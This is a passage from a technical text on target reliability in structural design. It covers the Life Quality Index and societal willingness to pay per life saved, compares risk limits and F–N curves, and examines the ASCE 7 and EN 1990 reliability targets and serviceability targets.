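The index combines how much people have to spend with how long they have to enjoy it. Let g be the yearly income per person that a society could spend on safety, e the life expectancy at birth, and w the share of a lifetime spent working. People then have (1 − w)e years for themselves. The index is

L = g^q × (1 − w)e,

where the exponent q sets the importance of income relative to time.

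People's working hours supply the value of q. More work brings in more income, but less than proportionally, because machines and buildings also contribute to output. If labour's share of output is b, income is proportional to w^b. The part of ln L that depends on w is then

qb ln w + ln(1 − w).

Suppose people have settled on the amount of work that gives them the best life. The derivative is zero at that point, so qb/w = 1/(1 − w), and

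q = (1/b) × w/(1 − w).

A safety measure leaves working time unchanged, so the constant factor 1 − w makes no difference to any comparison. Without it, the index is

L = g^q × e.

*Formal Criteria Derived from Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Faber, 2023) reports that in Switzerland, work takes up 11.2 per cent of all the hours in an average lifetime, including childhood, nights and retirement, and b is 0.722. This makes q 0.175. *Origin and Development of the LQI* (Lind and Nathwani, 2012) uses a general value of 0.2 for q.

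### From the index to a sum per life

A safety measure lowers income because it costs money, and it raises life expectancy. Society should adopt it only if L doesn't fall, which means

dg/g + (1/q) × de/e ≥ 0.

The most that each person should pay per year is therefore (g/q) × de/e. Faber puts the Swiss g at 35,931 francs. A measure that lengthened the average life by 1 per cent, or nearly ten months, would be worth up to about 2,050 francs per person every year, or about 1,800 francs if the exponent q were 0.2.

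Structural engineers instead need an amount of money per life saved. Suppose a measure prevents n deaths a year in a population of N. Each person's yearly risk of death falls by n/N, and life expectancy rises by a fraction Cx × n/N, where Cx depends on the population's ages and death rates. When all N people pay their share, N cancels out, and the SWTP per life is g × Cx/q.

The result also depends on whose lives the measure saves. For the United States, Faber lists $2.10 million if death rates fall by the same percentage at every age, which mainly helps old people, and $2.83 million if they fall by the same amount at every age. The higher figure, which Köhler also uses, suits structural failures better because a collapse kills people regardless of age. Both figures are based on 2008 incomes and an interest rate of 3 per cent. The higher one becomes $3.19 million at 2 per cent and $2.54 million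 at 4 per cent.

### What the index assumes about preferences

The derivation uses working hours to measure what people want. But employers, labour laws and unemployment also influence working hours, and a poor family may work long hours because it has to. In the formula, long hours count as a strong preference for income, which raises q and lowers the SWTP. If the Swiss spend 11.2 per cent of their lives working but would prefer 10 per cent, the correct q is 0.154 and they should pay about 14 per cent more for safety.

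The index also uses national averages. It gives the same result whether the rich or the poor pay for a safety measure, and whether the measure adds healthy years or years of illness. Faber wants decisions based on the LQI to respect any separate policy on how benefits and burdens are distributed.

The LQI has the advantage of relying on what societies do. Faber contrasts it with widely used measures of welfare and sustainability that rest on preferences stated at policy level. He sees no evidence that people really hold those preferences. He cites an empirical check by Rackwitz in 2002 and his own 2011 study with Virguez-Rodriguez, which found that the index covered 70 per cent of the world's population. This supports the LQI as a description of how income, working time and life expectancy go together, but data on working hours can't show whether people would endorse the resulting sum as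 a limit on safety spending.

### The acceptance rule

In the shared model, one more unit of p costs CI(γS + ω) a year, where γS is the societal interest rate. It saves NF × (−dPf/dp) lives a year, where NF is the expected number of deaths if the structure fails. Dividing the cost by the lives saved gives the cost of saving one more life, and the designer may stop once this reaches the SWTP. In symbols, investment continues until

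−dPf/dp ≤ K1 = CI(γS + ω) / (SWTP × NF).

For the office building, one more unit of p costs $15,000 a year. With five expected deaths, the cost of saving one more life rises steeply with strength:

| p | Yearly β | Yearly Pf | Cost of saving one more life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 2.14 | 1.6 × 10⁻² | $48,000 |
| 2.50 | 2.88 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | $390,000 |
| 3.01 | 3.45 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | $2.83 million |
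| 3.29 | 3.71 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | $8 million |
| 3.63 | 4.01 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | $28 million |

At the American SWTP of $2.83 million, β must be at least 3.45. The cost optimum is higher, at 3.71, because extra strength also protects the building and the businesses in it. The minimum exceeds the optimum only if SWTP × NF is larger than C0 + H, which is $40 million for this building, and that takes 15 expected deaths. With 50 expected deaths and the same H, the minimum β would be 4.01, and the owner would need to provide about 10 per cent more strength than at the optimum.

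The limit also constrains investors who require high returns. Köhler requires both private and public builders to check acceptability using the societal interest rate, even if a private builder optimises with a higher one. With six expected deaths in the office building instead of five, the minimum rises slightly above 3.49, the optimum for an investor who requires a 10 per cent return.

### The ISO minimum targets

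ISO 2394 sorts K1 into three ranges and sets a minimum one-year β for each, so designers can skip the calculation. *Target reliability indices for existing quay walls* (Roubos, Allaix and colleagues, 2019) traces the three values to a 2012 study led by Katharina Fischer. The last column shows what the shared model requires at the two ends of each range.

| Relative life-saving cost | K1 | Minimum β in ISO 2394 | Minimum β in the shared model |
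|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3.1 | 2.80 to 3.46 |
| Medium | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3.7 | 3.46 to 4.03 |
| Small | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 | 4.03 to 4.53 |

The ISO values lie near the middle of the model's ranges, so the minimum for a building near the edge of a range can be about 0.3 too high or too low. The office building has a K1 of 1.06 × 10⁻³, just inside the top row, where ISO's table sets a minimum of 3.1. The full calculation gives 3.45, so the table allows more than three times the failure probability. Increasing the expected deaths from five to six moves the building into the middle row and raises the table's minimum to 3.7, but the calculated minimum rises only to 3.49.

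The three values are the same as the JCSS optimum targets for minor consequences, so a designer who picks the same row in both tables never gets an optimum below the minimum. But the JCSS rows are based on the cost of safety relative to the cost of the building, while K1 is based on the cost of safety relative to the value of the lives saved. Safety measures in a crowded hall can be expensive compared with the building but cheap compared with the value of the lives they save.

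The minimum also falls as safety becomes more expensive, so it only partly answers the fairness objection to the JCSS cost rows. Roubos and colleagues show the size of the effect for quay walls whose failure would kill fewer than five people. The LQI criterion requires a yearly β of 3.6 for a new wall and 3.4 for repairs to an old one. Because repairs cost so much, an owner may leave an old wall unrepaired until β falls to 2.9. People working on the old wall may then face a failure probability more than ten times that of a new one.

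### The same office in Mali

A lower national income reduces the SWTP and therefore the minimum reliability. The table uses Faber's figures at 3 per cent interest, in dollars adjusted for purchasing power, with equal reductions in death rates at every age. The last column applies these figures to the office building, keeping all its costs the same.

| Country | Income per person, 2008 | SWTP | Minimum yearly β |
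|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $49,416 | $3,500,000 | 3.50 |
| United States | $42,809 | $2,833,000 | 3.45 |
| Japan | $31,464 | $2,036,000 | 3.36 |
| Brazil | $9,517 | $712,000 | 3.06 |
| China | $5,515 | $314,000 | 2.81 |
| India | $2,721 | $156,000 | 2.58 |
| Mali | $1,043 | $48,000 | 2.14 |

In Mali, the rule would allow a failure probability of 1.6 per cent a year, 57 times the American limit. American income is 41 times Mali's, but the American SWTP is 59 times higher because death rates and working lives also differ between the two countries. Cheaper construction would narrow the gap, but one more unit of p would have to cost about $5,000 instead of $300,000 to raise the Malian minimum to 3.45.

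A Malian owner with the same losses would still build to the cost optimum of 3.71. The minimum would matter only if a collapse could kill more than 800 people. For this building, the LQI gives people in Mali almost no protection beyond what the owner has a financial reason to provide.

Köhler rejects the objection that the rule values a Malian life at a sixtieth of an American one, arguing that money can't express the value of a life and that the SWTP is not such a value. In Köhler's account, the SWTP comes from small changes in the probability of death and indicates what a society is willing, or rather able, to pay. Roubos and colleagues also quote Rackwitz's view that human life is beyond measure. They see the threshold as a way to direct limited resources to the measures that save the most lives.

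This is a good reply to the charge of pricing lives. If Mali spent $2.83 million to prevent one death in an office building, it might forgo clinics or wells that could have prevented dozens. But the argument works only if the money saved on buildings goes to projects like these. The acceptance rule doesn't require this, and a developer who saves on steel may keep the difference. The occupants would then face the higher risk without anyone else becoming safer.

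Faber raises the problem for foreign aid, where one country pays and another bears the risk. He asks whether rich countries should apply their own safety preferences when they help poorer ones. He proposes calculating the LQI for the whole world and using a worldwide SWTP for decisions that cross borders, such as disaster relief, development aid, and rules for nuclear energy and international transport. He also lists building design as a possible use. A single worldwide value would raise the minimum in Mali, but someone would have to pay for the extra strength.

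JCSS's *Protocol for Risk-Informed Governance and Communication* (2025) says the LQI and willingness to pay may be relevant and calls the final choice between alternatives political.

### Comparison with the value of a statistical life

Governments that weigh safety rules against their costs often use a value of a statistical life, which is also a sum per death prevented. Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, distinguishes two traditions in economics. Transport and environmental economists use people's willingness to pay to reduce their own risk of dying, while health economists measure the benefit of treatment, mainly in quality-adjusted years of life. The LQI resembles both, since it counts years of life and converts them into money.

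The results can differ widely. The French value of €0.6 million that Calgaro and Gulvanessian mention is far below the SWTP of $2.6 million that Faber lists for France. For the office building, the cost optimum is safe enough at values below $8 million per life. A government with a higher official value would have to require more strength than the optimum provides if a collapse were expected to kill five people.

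Faber also calculates a societal value of a statistical life from the LQI, about 6 million francs for Switzerland, but uses it for compensation. In his scheme, compensation is part of the cost of failure and so affects the optimum, while the SWTP separately determines which designs are acceptable.

### Keeping deaths out of the optimum

In *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures* (2021, in a joint ASCE–ASME journal), Liu, Yang and Frangopol object to including deaths in the cost of failure because the optimum then depends on the monetary value an engineer assigns to a death. This can lead to too much or too little investment in safety. They propose leaving the cost of deaths out of the optimisation and separately calculating the lowest β that satisfies a fatality-risk criterion, such as the LQI rule. The target is the higher of this β and the optimal one.

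Suppose the office building's H of $30 million includes compensation for five deaths at $3.5 million each, the societal value that Faber lists for the United States. Without that compensation, C0 + H falls from $40 million to $22.5 million, and the optimal β falls from 3.71 to 3.57. The LQI minimum is still 3.45, which is below the new optimum, so the target becomes 3.57.

This separation lets a reader see whether money or life safety determined the target. The LQI rule, if used as the criterion, still requires putting a price on a death, because the SWTP is a sum per life. The separation also means that preventing further deaths no longer counts as a benefit once the minimum is met, even if it would be cheap.

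Roubos and colleagues take the opposite approach and add SWTP × NF to the other costs of failure. Their optimum cannot be below the LQI minimum at the same interest rate, because it includes economic losses as well as the same deaths. For new quay walls with fewer than five expected deaths, the optimum is 3.8 and the minimum is 3.6. Both are 4.5 where hundreds could die and the deaths outweigh all other losses.

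### Limits on individual risk

A regulator can also limit the yearly risk to any one person, whatever it costs to reduce. Roubos and colleagues write the resulting requirement as

Pf ≤ limit / [P(present) × (1 − P(escape)) × P(d|f)],

where P(d|f) now covers only people who are present and don't escape.

An office worker might spend 20 per cent of the year in a building, have no time to escape, and have a 1 in 10 chance of dying if it collapses. For this worker, the Dutch limit of 1 in 100,000 a year allows a failure probability of 5 in 10,000, or a β of 3.29. A limit of 1 in a million requires a β of 3.89. For someone who never leaves the building, as regulators may assume when they plan housing near a hazardous site, the same limits require 3.72 and 4.26.

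These limits protect a lone worker much better than the LQI does. If the office building had only one permanent occupant, with the same 1 in 10 chance of dying, NF would be 0.1 and the LQI minimum β would be 2.21. The occupant's yearly risk of death could then exceed 1 in 1,000. The LQI is stricter for a large crowd, because its minimum β rises with the expected number of deaths, while an individual limit requires the same β for one occupant as for a thousand.

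A place that people pass through quickly can also meet an annual limit even if it is dangerous for the time they spend there. Faber gives the example of a one-kilometre tunnel that 10 million people drive through each year at 50 kilometres an hour, and where one person dies every ten years on average. A commuter who makes 500 trips a year has a yearly risk of 5 in a million, which meets the limit of 1 in 100,000. But all the travellers together spend less than 23 years in the tunnel annually, so the death rate per year of exposure is 4.4 in 1,000, about nine times the rate he lists for American construction workers in 2007. Half the deaths occur in the middle 100 metres, where the rate is five times the average for the whole tunnel.

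He therefore prefers to compare activities by deaths per year of exposure, and to judge their acceptability by the cost of saving more lives. He also considers it meaningless to ask how much risk is "acceptable" to impose on others, since nobody may knowingly take the life of a person picked at random from a group. But a spending rule also leaves some people exposed to a risk they didn't choose. Whoever sets the SWTP in effect decides how large that risk may be, whereas an individual limit at least makes it explicit.

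### F–N curves and aversion to many deaths at once

Group-risk limits depend on how many people an accident kills. An F–N curve shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people, and a regulator draws a line that the curve must stay below. The Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers (IGEM) uses two lines. The highest tolerable frequency is 1 in 100 a year divided by N, and a frequency below 1 in 10,000 a year divided by N is broadly acceptable. For accidents that kill five or more people, the lines are at 2 in 1,000 and 2 in 100,000 a year. The office building at its cost optimum, with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, would fall between them.

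F–N limits don't depend on the cost of safety, so rich and poor owners face the same limit. They do depend on what the regulator counts as one system. A thousand office buildings could each stay below the limit while the city that contains them exceeds it. The committee then has to choose whether to apply the limit to each building or to the city, and the curve provides no basis for choosing. DNV GL (2015) surveys individual, societal and cost–benefit criteria in different industries.

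The slope of the line reflects how much worse a society considers one large accident than many small ones. If the permitted frequency is proportional to 1/N, an accident that kills 100 people may happen a hundredth as often as one that kills a single person, so the expected number of deaths permitted is the same for both. A steeper line, proportional to 1/N², reflects aversion to multiple deaths and permits the 100-death accident only one ten-thousandth as often as the single-death accident.

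The LQI includes no such aversion. Its formula contains life expectancy, which falls by the same amount whether 100 people die together or separately, and K1 contains only the expected number of deaths. If a collapse of the office building would kill 50 people instead of five, the minimum β rises from 3.45 to 4.01. If the rule used the square of the number of deaths, the tenfold increase would count as a hundredfold increase and the minimum would rise to 4.51, which requires 18 per cent more strength than 4.01.

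Such aversion can be a reasonable ground for demanding more safety where a crowd is at risk, because a disaster can do harm beyond the deaths themselves. A village that loses 100 people in one night may lose its school, its fire brigade and most of its families, while 100 deaths spread across a country leave every community functioning. A collapse may also lead the authorities to close similar buildings for months.

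The argument against aversion is that it leads to more deaths. If a society pays twice as much to prevent a death in a disaster as to prevent one in an ordinary accident, it could save more people by moving some of the money to ordinary accidents. For most buildings, it is better to estimate the additional harm and include it in H, which raises the optimum without valuing a victim of a large accident more highly than a victim of a small one. This requires someone to put a figure on the loss of a community, and it assumes that the affected society can still rebuild. The LQI has a similar restriction, since its derivation covers only small changes in income and life expectancy.

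## Risk categories and target reliabilities in United States codes

ASCE 7 and the International Building Code (IBC) both sort buildings into four classes, called Risk Categories I to IV. The highest category includes hospitals and fire stations, even if a collapse would kill few people, because a town needs them after an earthquake. The IBC has the more detailed list, and designers who work under it must use that list instead of ASCE 7's. ASCE keeps its own list general because, in its words, acceptable risk is "an issue of public policy rather than purely a technical one" (quoted in Showalter and Hyde, 2024, *2024 IBC Significant Structural Changes Risk Categories (IBC Chapter 16)*). A city can change the list when it adopts the code, and an owner can choose a higher category than the code requires.

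### From farm buildings to fire stations

The examples below come from local copies of the IBC table, namely the City of Tampa's *Risk Category of Buildings and Other Structures* and lists from Palm Beach County and the engineering firm F&R, in *Speaking in Code August 2020* (2020).

| Risk Category | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low hazard to life | Farm buildings, minor storage, some temporary facilities |
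| II | Everything not listed elsewhere | Most homes, offices and factories |
| III | Substantial hazard to life | Assembly buildings for more than 300 people, schools for more than 250, colleges for more than 500, most other buildings for more than 5,000 |
| IV | Essential facilities | Emergency hospitals, fire, rescue and ambulance stations |

The barn is therefore in Category I, the ordinary office in Category II and the concert hall in Category III.

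The thresholds refer to an occupant load that the designer calculates from the floor area. This load can differ greatly from the number of people inside. For parking garages, the IBC assumes one person per 200 square feet, so an airport garage of more than a million square feet counted as holding over 5,000 people and could be assigned to Category III, although that many people were very unlikely to be there during a storm or an earthquake. The 2024 IBC now puts most freestanding garages in Category II.

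A building with several uses takes the highest category that any of them requires. Structurally separate parts can have their own categories, but a wing that supplies electricity to a Category IV hospital must also be in Category IV.

### Category IV and loss of function

The IBC defines essential facilities as those that need to keep working during and after an extreme event. Showalter and Hyde, who work for the organisation that publishes the IBC, give the example of a roof over parking for emergency vehicles, which belongs in Category IV because its collapse could put ambulances out of service. Solar panels and batteries also belong in Category IV if they are a fire station's only backup power.

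The 2024 edition widened the category to include buildings "where loss of function represents a substantial hazard". It now covers nursing homes, most jails, and public utilities that supply power or treat water. Ordinary buildings may be out of use for weeks or months after an earthquake or hurricane, but a hospital can't easily evacuate patients under anaesthesia, and a jail can't quickly move prisoners.

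Category IV buildings, such as hospitals, need more than a low probability of collapse. A hospital whose frame survives an earthquake may still have to close because its pipes and generators have failed. Showalter and Hyde note that the requirements for such non-structural systems are identical for Categories II and III but much stricter for Category IV.

### The manner of failure

ASCE 7-22 sets its targets by Risk Category and by the manner of failure. The targets are least demanding for gradual failures that stay local and most demanding for sudden failures that spread widely. Three targets show how much each criterion matters. *What Has Changed and Why?*, an article in the American engineering magazine STRUCTURE, gives the first, and *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?*, from the same magazine, gives the second. The National Academies give the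 third, which is for the 2010 edition.

| Risk Category | Manner of failure | Yearly Pf | β, 50 years | β, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Gradual and local | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| III | Gradual and local | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| II | Sudden and widespread | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 | 4.8 |

American documents are easy to misread because they usually pair a yearly failure probability with a 50-year β. A β of 3.0 corresponds to a 1.3 in 1,000 chance of failure over 50 years.

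The permitted failure probability falls by a factor of 2.4 from Category II to Category III, but by a factor of 43 from a gradual, local failure to a sudden, widespread one. An office beam (Category II) whose failure would bring down several floors without warning therefore has a much stricter target than a concert-hall beam (Category III) that would sag first and damage nothing else. EN 1990's classes don't distinguish failures by how suddenly they happen or how far they spread.

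The cost of safety also affects some American targets. According to the National Academies, designers of the first American probability-based rules set a target β of about 4.0 for connections and 3.0 for the members they join, so that the member would fail first. Most of a connection's cost is in fabrication, so adding a little more material barely raises its price.

*A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* (2025) criticises the Risk Categories for making failure rarer without making it less damaging. It proposes an additional check on how far strength falls short of the load when failure occurs. The criticism is fair of the categories, since a higher design load doesn't make a brittle member ductile, but the table of target reliabilities does account for how a structure fails. The shortfall in strength is also an imperfect measure of damage, because a brittle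 beam that is 5 per cent too weak can do as much damage as one that is 30 per cent too weak.

### A rarer wind instead of a larger factor

Until 2010, according to the wind engineers at CPP Wind, American engineers started from the wind speed with a 50-year return period, which had a 1 in 50 chance of being exceeded in any year, and multiplied the resulting load by an importance factor. This factor resembles the Eurocode's KFI. The 2010 edition of ASCE 7 replaced the importance factor with separate maps showing rarer winds for more important buildings. It also dropped the general load factor of 1.6, because 1.6 times the 50-year load roughly equals the 700-year load.

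McAllister, Wang and Ellingwood (2018), in *Determining Mean Recurrence Intervals for Updated Wind Maps in ASCE 7-16*, calculated which return periods would meet the ASCE 7 targets and recommended the four in the table. The other columns show the chance of a stronger wind within 50 years and, for the shared model, the effect on the design load and β.

| Risk Category | Return period | Chance in 50 years | Design load relative to Category II | Change in β |
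|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 300 years | 15% | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| II | 700 years | 7% | 1.00 | 0 |
| III | 1,700 years | 3% | 1.08 | +0.23 |
| IV | 3,000 years | 2% | 1.13 | +0.37 |

The model's increase of 0.23 from Category II to Category III is close to the 0.20 difference between their one-year targets for gradual, local failure. In the 2010 edition, Categories III and IV shared the 1,700-year map, although their targets differ.

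The Category II design wind has a 700-year return period, so the chance of exceeding it in any year is 1 in 700. This is nearly 50 times the target yearly probability of gradual, local failure. Most buildings should survive such a wind because their design strength is also set conservatively.

McAllister and colleagues also revisited the National Bureau of Standards' finding that reliability under wind was low. The strongest wind seldom blows from the worst direction for a building, and a newer allowance for this raised the calculated reliability. Outside regions exposed to tropical storms, reliability under wind is now comparable to reliability under gravity loads.

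Choosing a rarer wind has an advantage over multiplying the load. The rarer wind automatically adds more load where the wind is more variable, while a fixed multiplier adds the same percentage everywhere. In the shared model, the two methods compare as follows:

| Load's coefficient of variation | Extra load at 1,700 years instead of 700 | β gained | β gained from a fixed 8 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
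| 0.20 | 5% | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 0.30 | 8% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.40 | 11% | 0.24 | 0.19 |

ASCE 7-22 introduced tornado loads, but only for Categories III and IV. The increase in load between these categories can be much larger for tornadoes than for ordinary wind, so no single importance factor could produce both increases. STRUCTURE gives design wind speeds for Mayfield, Kentucky, where a tornado heavily damaged a candle factory in December 2021. For ordinary wind, moving from Category III to Category IV raises the speed from 113 to 118 miles per hour and, because pressure rises with the square of the speed, the pressure by 9 per cent. For tornadoes striking a building of 40,000 square feet, the speed rises from 82 to 101 miles per hour and the pressure by 52 per cent.

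Even the Category IV speed is far below the Mayfield tornado's estimated winds of 166 to 200 miles per hour, which have a return period of about 100,000 years there. Press reports said that the committee had left out Category II to hold down construction costs. A committee member disputed this in a private communication, saying that a study had found that the weaker tornadoes covered by the standard would govern the design only in Categories III and IV.

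### Snow and floods

For snow, the 2022 edition maps a separate load for each risk category, chosen to reach the target reliability at each location. The load factor is therefore 1.0, and the importance factor is no longer used. Previously, engineers multiplied the 50-year snow load by 1.6 and by an importance factor that ranged from 0.8 in Category I to 1.2 in Category IV. The factor of 1.6 came from the average behaviour of snow at eight locations, so it was too high in some regions and too low in others.

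The committee fixes how rare the design event is for wind, but for snow it fixes the reliability, so the rarity of the design load can differ from place to place. STRUCTURE's *Snow and Rain Loads in ASCE 7-22* compared the old and new roof loads at 65 locations. Most new loads were between 0.91 and 1.30 times the old ones, with an average of 1.12, but the loads at a few locations changed drastically.

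ASCE has also issued a flood supplement to the 2022 edition. Stormwater's *ASCE updates ASCE/SEI 7-22 standard to protect against 500-year flood events* (2023) reports that the supplement ties flood design to the Risk Category and replaces the 100-year flood with the 500-year flood as the reference. The chance of a flood exceeding the reference over 50 years falls from 39 to 10 per cent. ASCE updates or reaffirms its standards every five or six years, so the next edition should appear by about 2028.

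### Collapse in the maximum considered earthquake

Earthquake design has separate targets, which refer to the collapse of the whole structure. The designer works from the maximum considered earthquake, a rare and severe level of ground shaking mapped for each site. The software maker ideCAD lists the 2016 edition's target probabilities of collapse if this shaking occurs. The importance factors, which multiply the earthquake force the designer must assume, are from the 2022 edition.

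| Risk Category | Chance of total or partial collapse | Importance factor |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | 10% | 1.00 |
| III | 6% | 1.25 |
| IV | 2.5% | 1.50 |

At most American sites, a structure with the standard 10 per cent chance also has a 1 per cent chance of collapse over 50 years, or about 2 in 10,000 a year. A simple calculation connects the two figures. Suppose the shaking that a building can survive is lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for its logarithm. If the maximum considered earthquake has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the building, the median building can survive shaking 2.16 times as strong. Suppose also that the yearly frequency of exceeding a given level of shaking falls in proportion to that level raised to the power k. The yearly collapse rate is then

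λ = ν × 2.16⁻ᵏ × exp(0.18k²),

where ν is the yearly frequency of exceeding the maximum considered shaking. The last factor allows for buildings that are weaker or stronger than the median. For k between 2 and 3, λ is about half of ν. A collapse rate of 2 in 10,000 a year therefore requires a maximum considered earthquake with a return period of roughly 2,200 to 2,500 years.

If the importance factor raises a building's capacity in proportion, a factor of 1.5 lowers the chance of collapse in this earthquake from 10 to 2.5 per cent, which matches the Category IV value. A factor of 1.25 lowers it to 5 per cent, slightly below the 6 per cent in the table. The chance of collapse over 50 years falls by a smaller proportion, from 1 per cent to between 0.3 and 0.44 per cent in Category IV, because part of the risk comes from stronger earthquakes. In the shared model, which suits ordinary wind better,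 50 per cent more strength would cut the failure probability more than 300-fold.

### Why the earthquake targets are weaker

For an ordinary building, the target yearly probability of collapse from earthquakes, 2 in 10,000, is about seven times the probability that ASCE 7 allows for gradual, local failures under other loads. The gap in collapse risk is wider, because the ASCE 7 figure for other loads is for the failure of single members. If one frame collapses for every ten member failures, as the National Academies estimate, the earthquake target allows roughly 70 times as many collapses as the target for other loads.

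The cost of safety justifies part of this gap. To halve the collapse risk from earthquakes, a designer needs 26 to 41 per cent more strength for k between 2 and 3. In the office example, about 6 per cent is enough to halve the failure probability under an ordinary load. Applying Rackwitz's condition to the earthquake formula gives

Pf = CI·p(γ + ω) / [k(C0 + H)].

If the owner spends $1 million on earthquake strength, about the cost of strength against ordinary loads in the office's optimal design, the optimal failure probability is 4 to 6 in 10,000 a year, four to six times the optimum for ordinary loads. The ASCE earthquake target of 2 in 10,000 is stricter than that, so cost alone gives no reason to call it too lax. Most of the gap between the earthquake target and the targets for other loads arises because the targets for other loads are so strict, a result of the calibration to existing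 buildings described earlier.

This calculation treats the office as if it collapsed alone. A large earthquake can destroy thousands of buildings at once, overwhelming hospitals and leaving too few builders for repairs. If these effects raised the total loss per collapse from $40 million to between $83 million and $125 million, the ASCE target would be optimal.

Cost also can't explain why most of the country has the same target for collapse risk. Making buildings resist earthquakes costs more in Los Angeles than in Boston, so balancing cost against risk would lead to a higher collapse risk in Los Angeles. The uniform target gives people in both cities similar protection.

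American engineers set much stricter earthquake targets where the consequences warrant them. The 2005 edition of ASCE's separate standard for nuclear facilities limits the yearly probability of failure to 1 in 100,000 for structures that must confine highly hazardous material. This is a twentieth of the collapse risk for an ordinary building, and the structures must also remain almost undamaged.

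### An ordinary office under ASCE 7 and EN 1990

The two codes can be compared over 50 years, treating the years as independent where a yearly probability has to be converted:

| Target for an ordinary office | Pf over 50 years | β, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| ASCE 7, gradual and local failure | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 |
| EN 1990, CC2 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 |
| ASCE 7, sudden and widespread failure | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 |

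Whether ASCE 7 or EN 1990 looks more demanding depends on the member. ASCE 7 allows about 21 times the failure probability that EN 1990 does for a beam that bends visibly before it breaks, but half the EN 1990 probability for a member whose sudden failure would spread.

The two targets are a poor guide to the relative strength of the beams. If both codes made the same assumptions about load and strength, the shared model would require 25 per cent more strength for the Eurocode's 3.8 than for the American 3.0. For the office floor in the earlier KFI example, American load factors of 1.2 and 1.6 produce a design load of 6.8 kN/m², compared with 7.05 kN/m² under the Eurocode. But American steel designers may count on only 90 per cent of a beam's nominal bending strength, while the Eurocode's recommended factor lets designers use all of it. The American beam therefore needs enough nominal strength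 to carry 7.56 kN/m², about 7 per cent more than the European one, despite its lower target.

The contradiction arises because each committee calculated β with its own assumptions about loads and materials. The American 3.0 also describes typical existing members, while 3.8 is presented as a minimum in Annex B of EN 1990. The open questions about target reliability that Vrouwenvelder lists include this difference between averages and minimums and the difference between members and whole systems. A fair comparison would require designing the same set of buildings under both codes and then calculating every β with one probabilistic model, as Köhler and colleagues did for the three Eurocode load formulas.

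## Lower targets for serviceability failures

Engineers accept a far higher probability that a floor will sag too much than that it will collapse. When safety measures have a normal cost, JCSS sets a one-year target β of 4.2 for the collapse of an ordinary structure and 1.7 for lasting serviceability damage. The permitted probability of the damage is therefore more than 3,000 times that of the collapse. JCSS can set the serviceability target this low because it defines serviceability failures as involving no loss of life or limb.

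### Temporary and lasting failures

CEN's 2020 draft of the new EN 1990 requires designers to distinguish between reversible and irreversible serviceability limit states. A floor that sags under a crowd and straightens when the people leave has passed a reversible limit state. If the load leaves a beam permanently bent, the limit state is irreversible. JCSS's *Principles of limit state design* points out that such damage remains until somebody repairs the structure.

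The same movement can exceed both a reversible and an irreversible limit state. The floor may recover completely after the party, but a plaster partition on it may have cracked. The designer therefore has to check the same sag twice, once for the guests' comfort and once for the partition.

Lasting damage deserves a higher target because it remains after the overload ends. Discomfort stops when the load is removed, but a cracked partition stays cracked for years unless the owner pays for repairs and closes the office. A single overload in 50 years is enough to crack the partition, so the designer has to consider the heaviest load the floor is likely to carry, whereas comfort depends more on the loads it carries often.

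### The published targets

The JCSS targets for irreversible states vary with the cost of safety, as its collapse targets do, and designers may depart from them by about 0.3. JCSS gives no general values for reversible states.

Two papers by a group at Stellenbosch University and its co-authors give other targets. Way, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Serviceability limit state target reliability for concrete structures*, report a codified one-year target of 2.9 for irreversible states, calibrated to existing practice. Way, McLeod and Viljoen (2023), in *Basis of serviceability limit state target reliability*, describe lifetime targets of 0 for reversible states and 1.5 for irreversible states as widely accepted.

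| Target | Reference period | β | Probability in that period | Probability over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCSS, irreversible, large cost of safety | One year | 1.3 | 9.7% | 99% |
| JCSS, irreversible, normal cost | One year | 1.7 | 4.5% | 90% |
| JCSS, irreversible, small cost | One year | 2.3 | 1.1% | 42% |
| Calibrated to practice, irreversible | One year | 2.9 | 0.19% | 9% |
| Lifetime target, irreversible | Lifetime, taken as 50 years | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
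| Lifetime target, reversible | Lifetime, taken as 50 years | 0 | 50% | 50% |

For the one-year targets, the last column treats the years as independent. On that basis, the annual target of 2.9 is close to the lifetime target of 1.5, but the JCSS annual target of 1.7 is much weaker than the lifetime target, even though its number is higher. The gap is smaller if strength persists from year to year. In the shared model, an annual β of 1.7 gives a 68 per cent chance of failure over 50 years, still about ten times the lifetime target's 6.7 per cent.

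The origin of the lifetime targets is obscure. In the thesis *Target reliability of concrete structures governed by serviceability limit state design* (2018), Van Nierop attributes the 1.5 to ISO 2394 but finds it unclear how ISO obtained it. According to ISO, the 2015 edition of the standard changed the general basis for safety and reliability requirements from heuristics to risk and socio-economics. Van Nierop still cited 1.5 as the current recommendation three years later. CEN's draft gives target values of β only for ultimate limit states.

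### Which load to check

In everyday design, engineers compare a floor's sag with a limit, and the kind of limit state determines how much load they assume. With one permanent load G and one variable load Q, CEN's draft offers three combinations:

- The characteristic combination, G + Q, is generally for irreversible states.
- The frequent combination, G + ψ₁Q, is generally for reversible states.
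- The quasi-permanent combination, G + ψ₂Q, is generally for long-term effects and appearance.

(With several variable loads, the less important ones enter at reduced values.)

In buildings, a variable load exceeds its frequent value, ψ₁Q, 1 per cent of the time. A floor load exceeds its quasi-permanent value, ψ₂Q, half the time. For offices, ψ₁ is 0.5 and ψ₂ is 0.3; for storage floors, they are 0.9 and 0.8 because stored goods stay in place. For road traffic on bridges, the frequent value instead has a return period of one week.

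In serviceability checks, all partial factors on loads equal 1.0 and the consequence factor kF doesn't appear, so the harm a collapse would do has no effect on the load. A concert hall still has a higher ψ₁ than an office, 0.7 instead of 0.5, because crowds load its floor heavily more of the time.

### An office floor checked both ways

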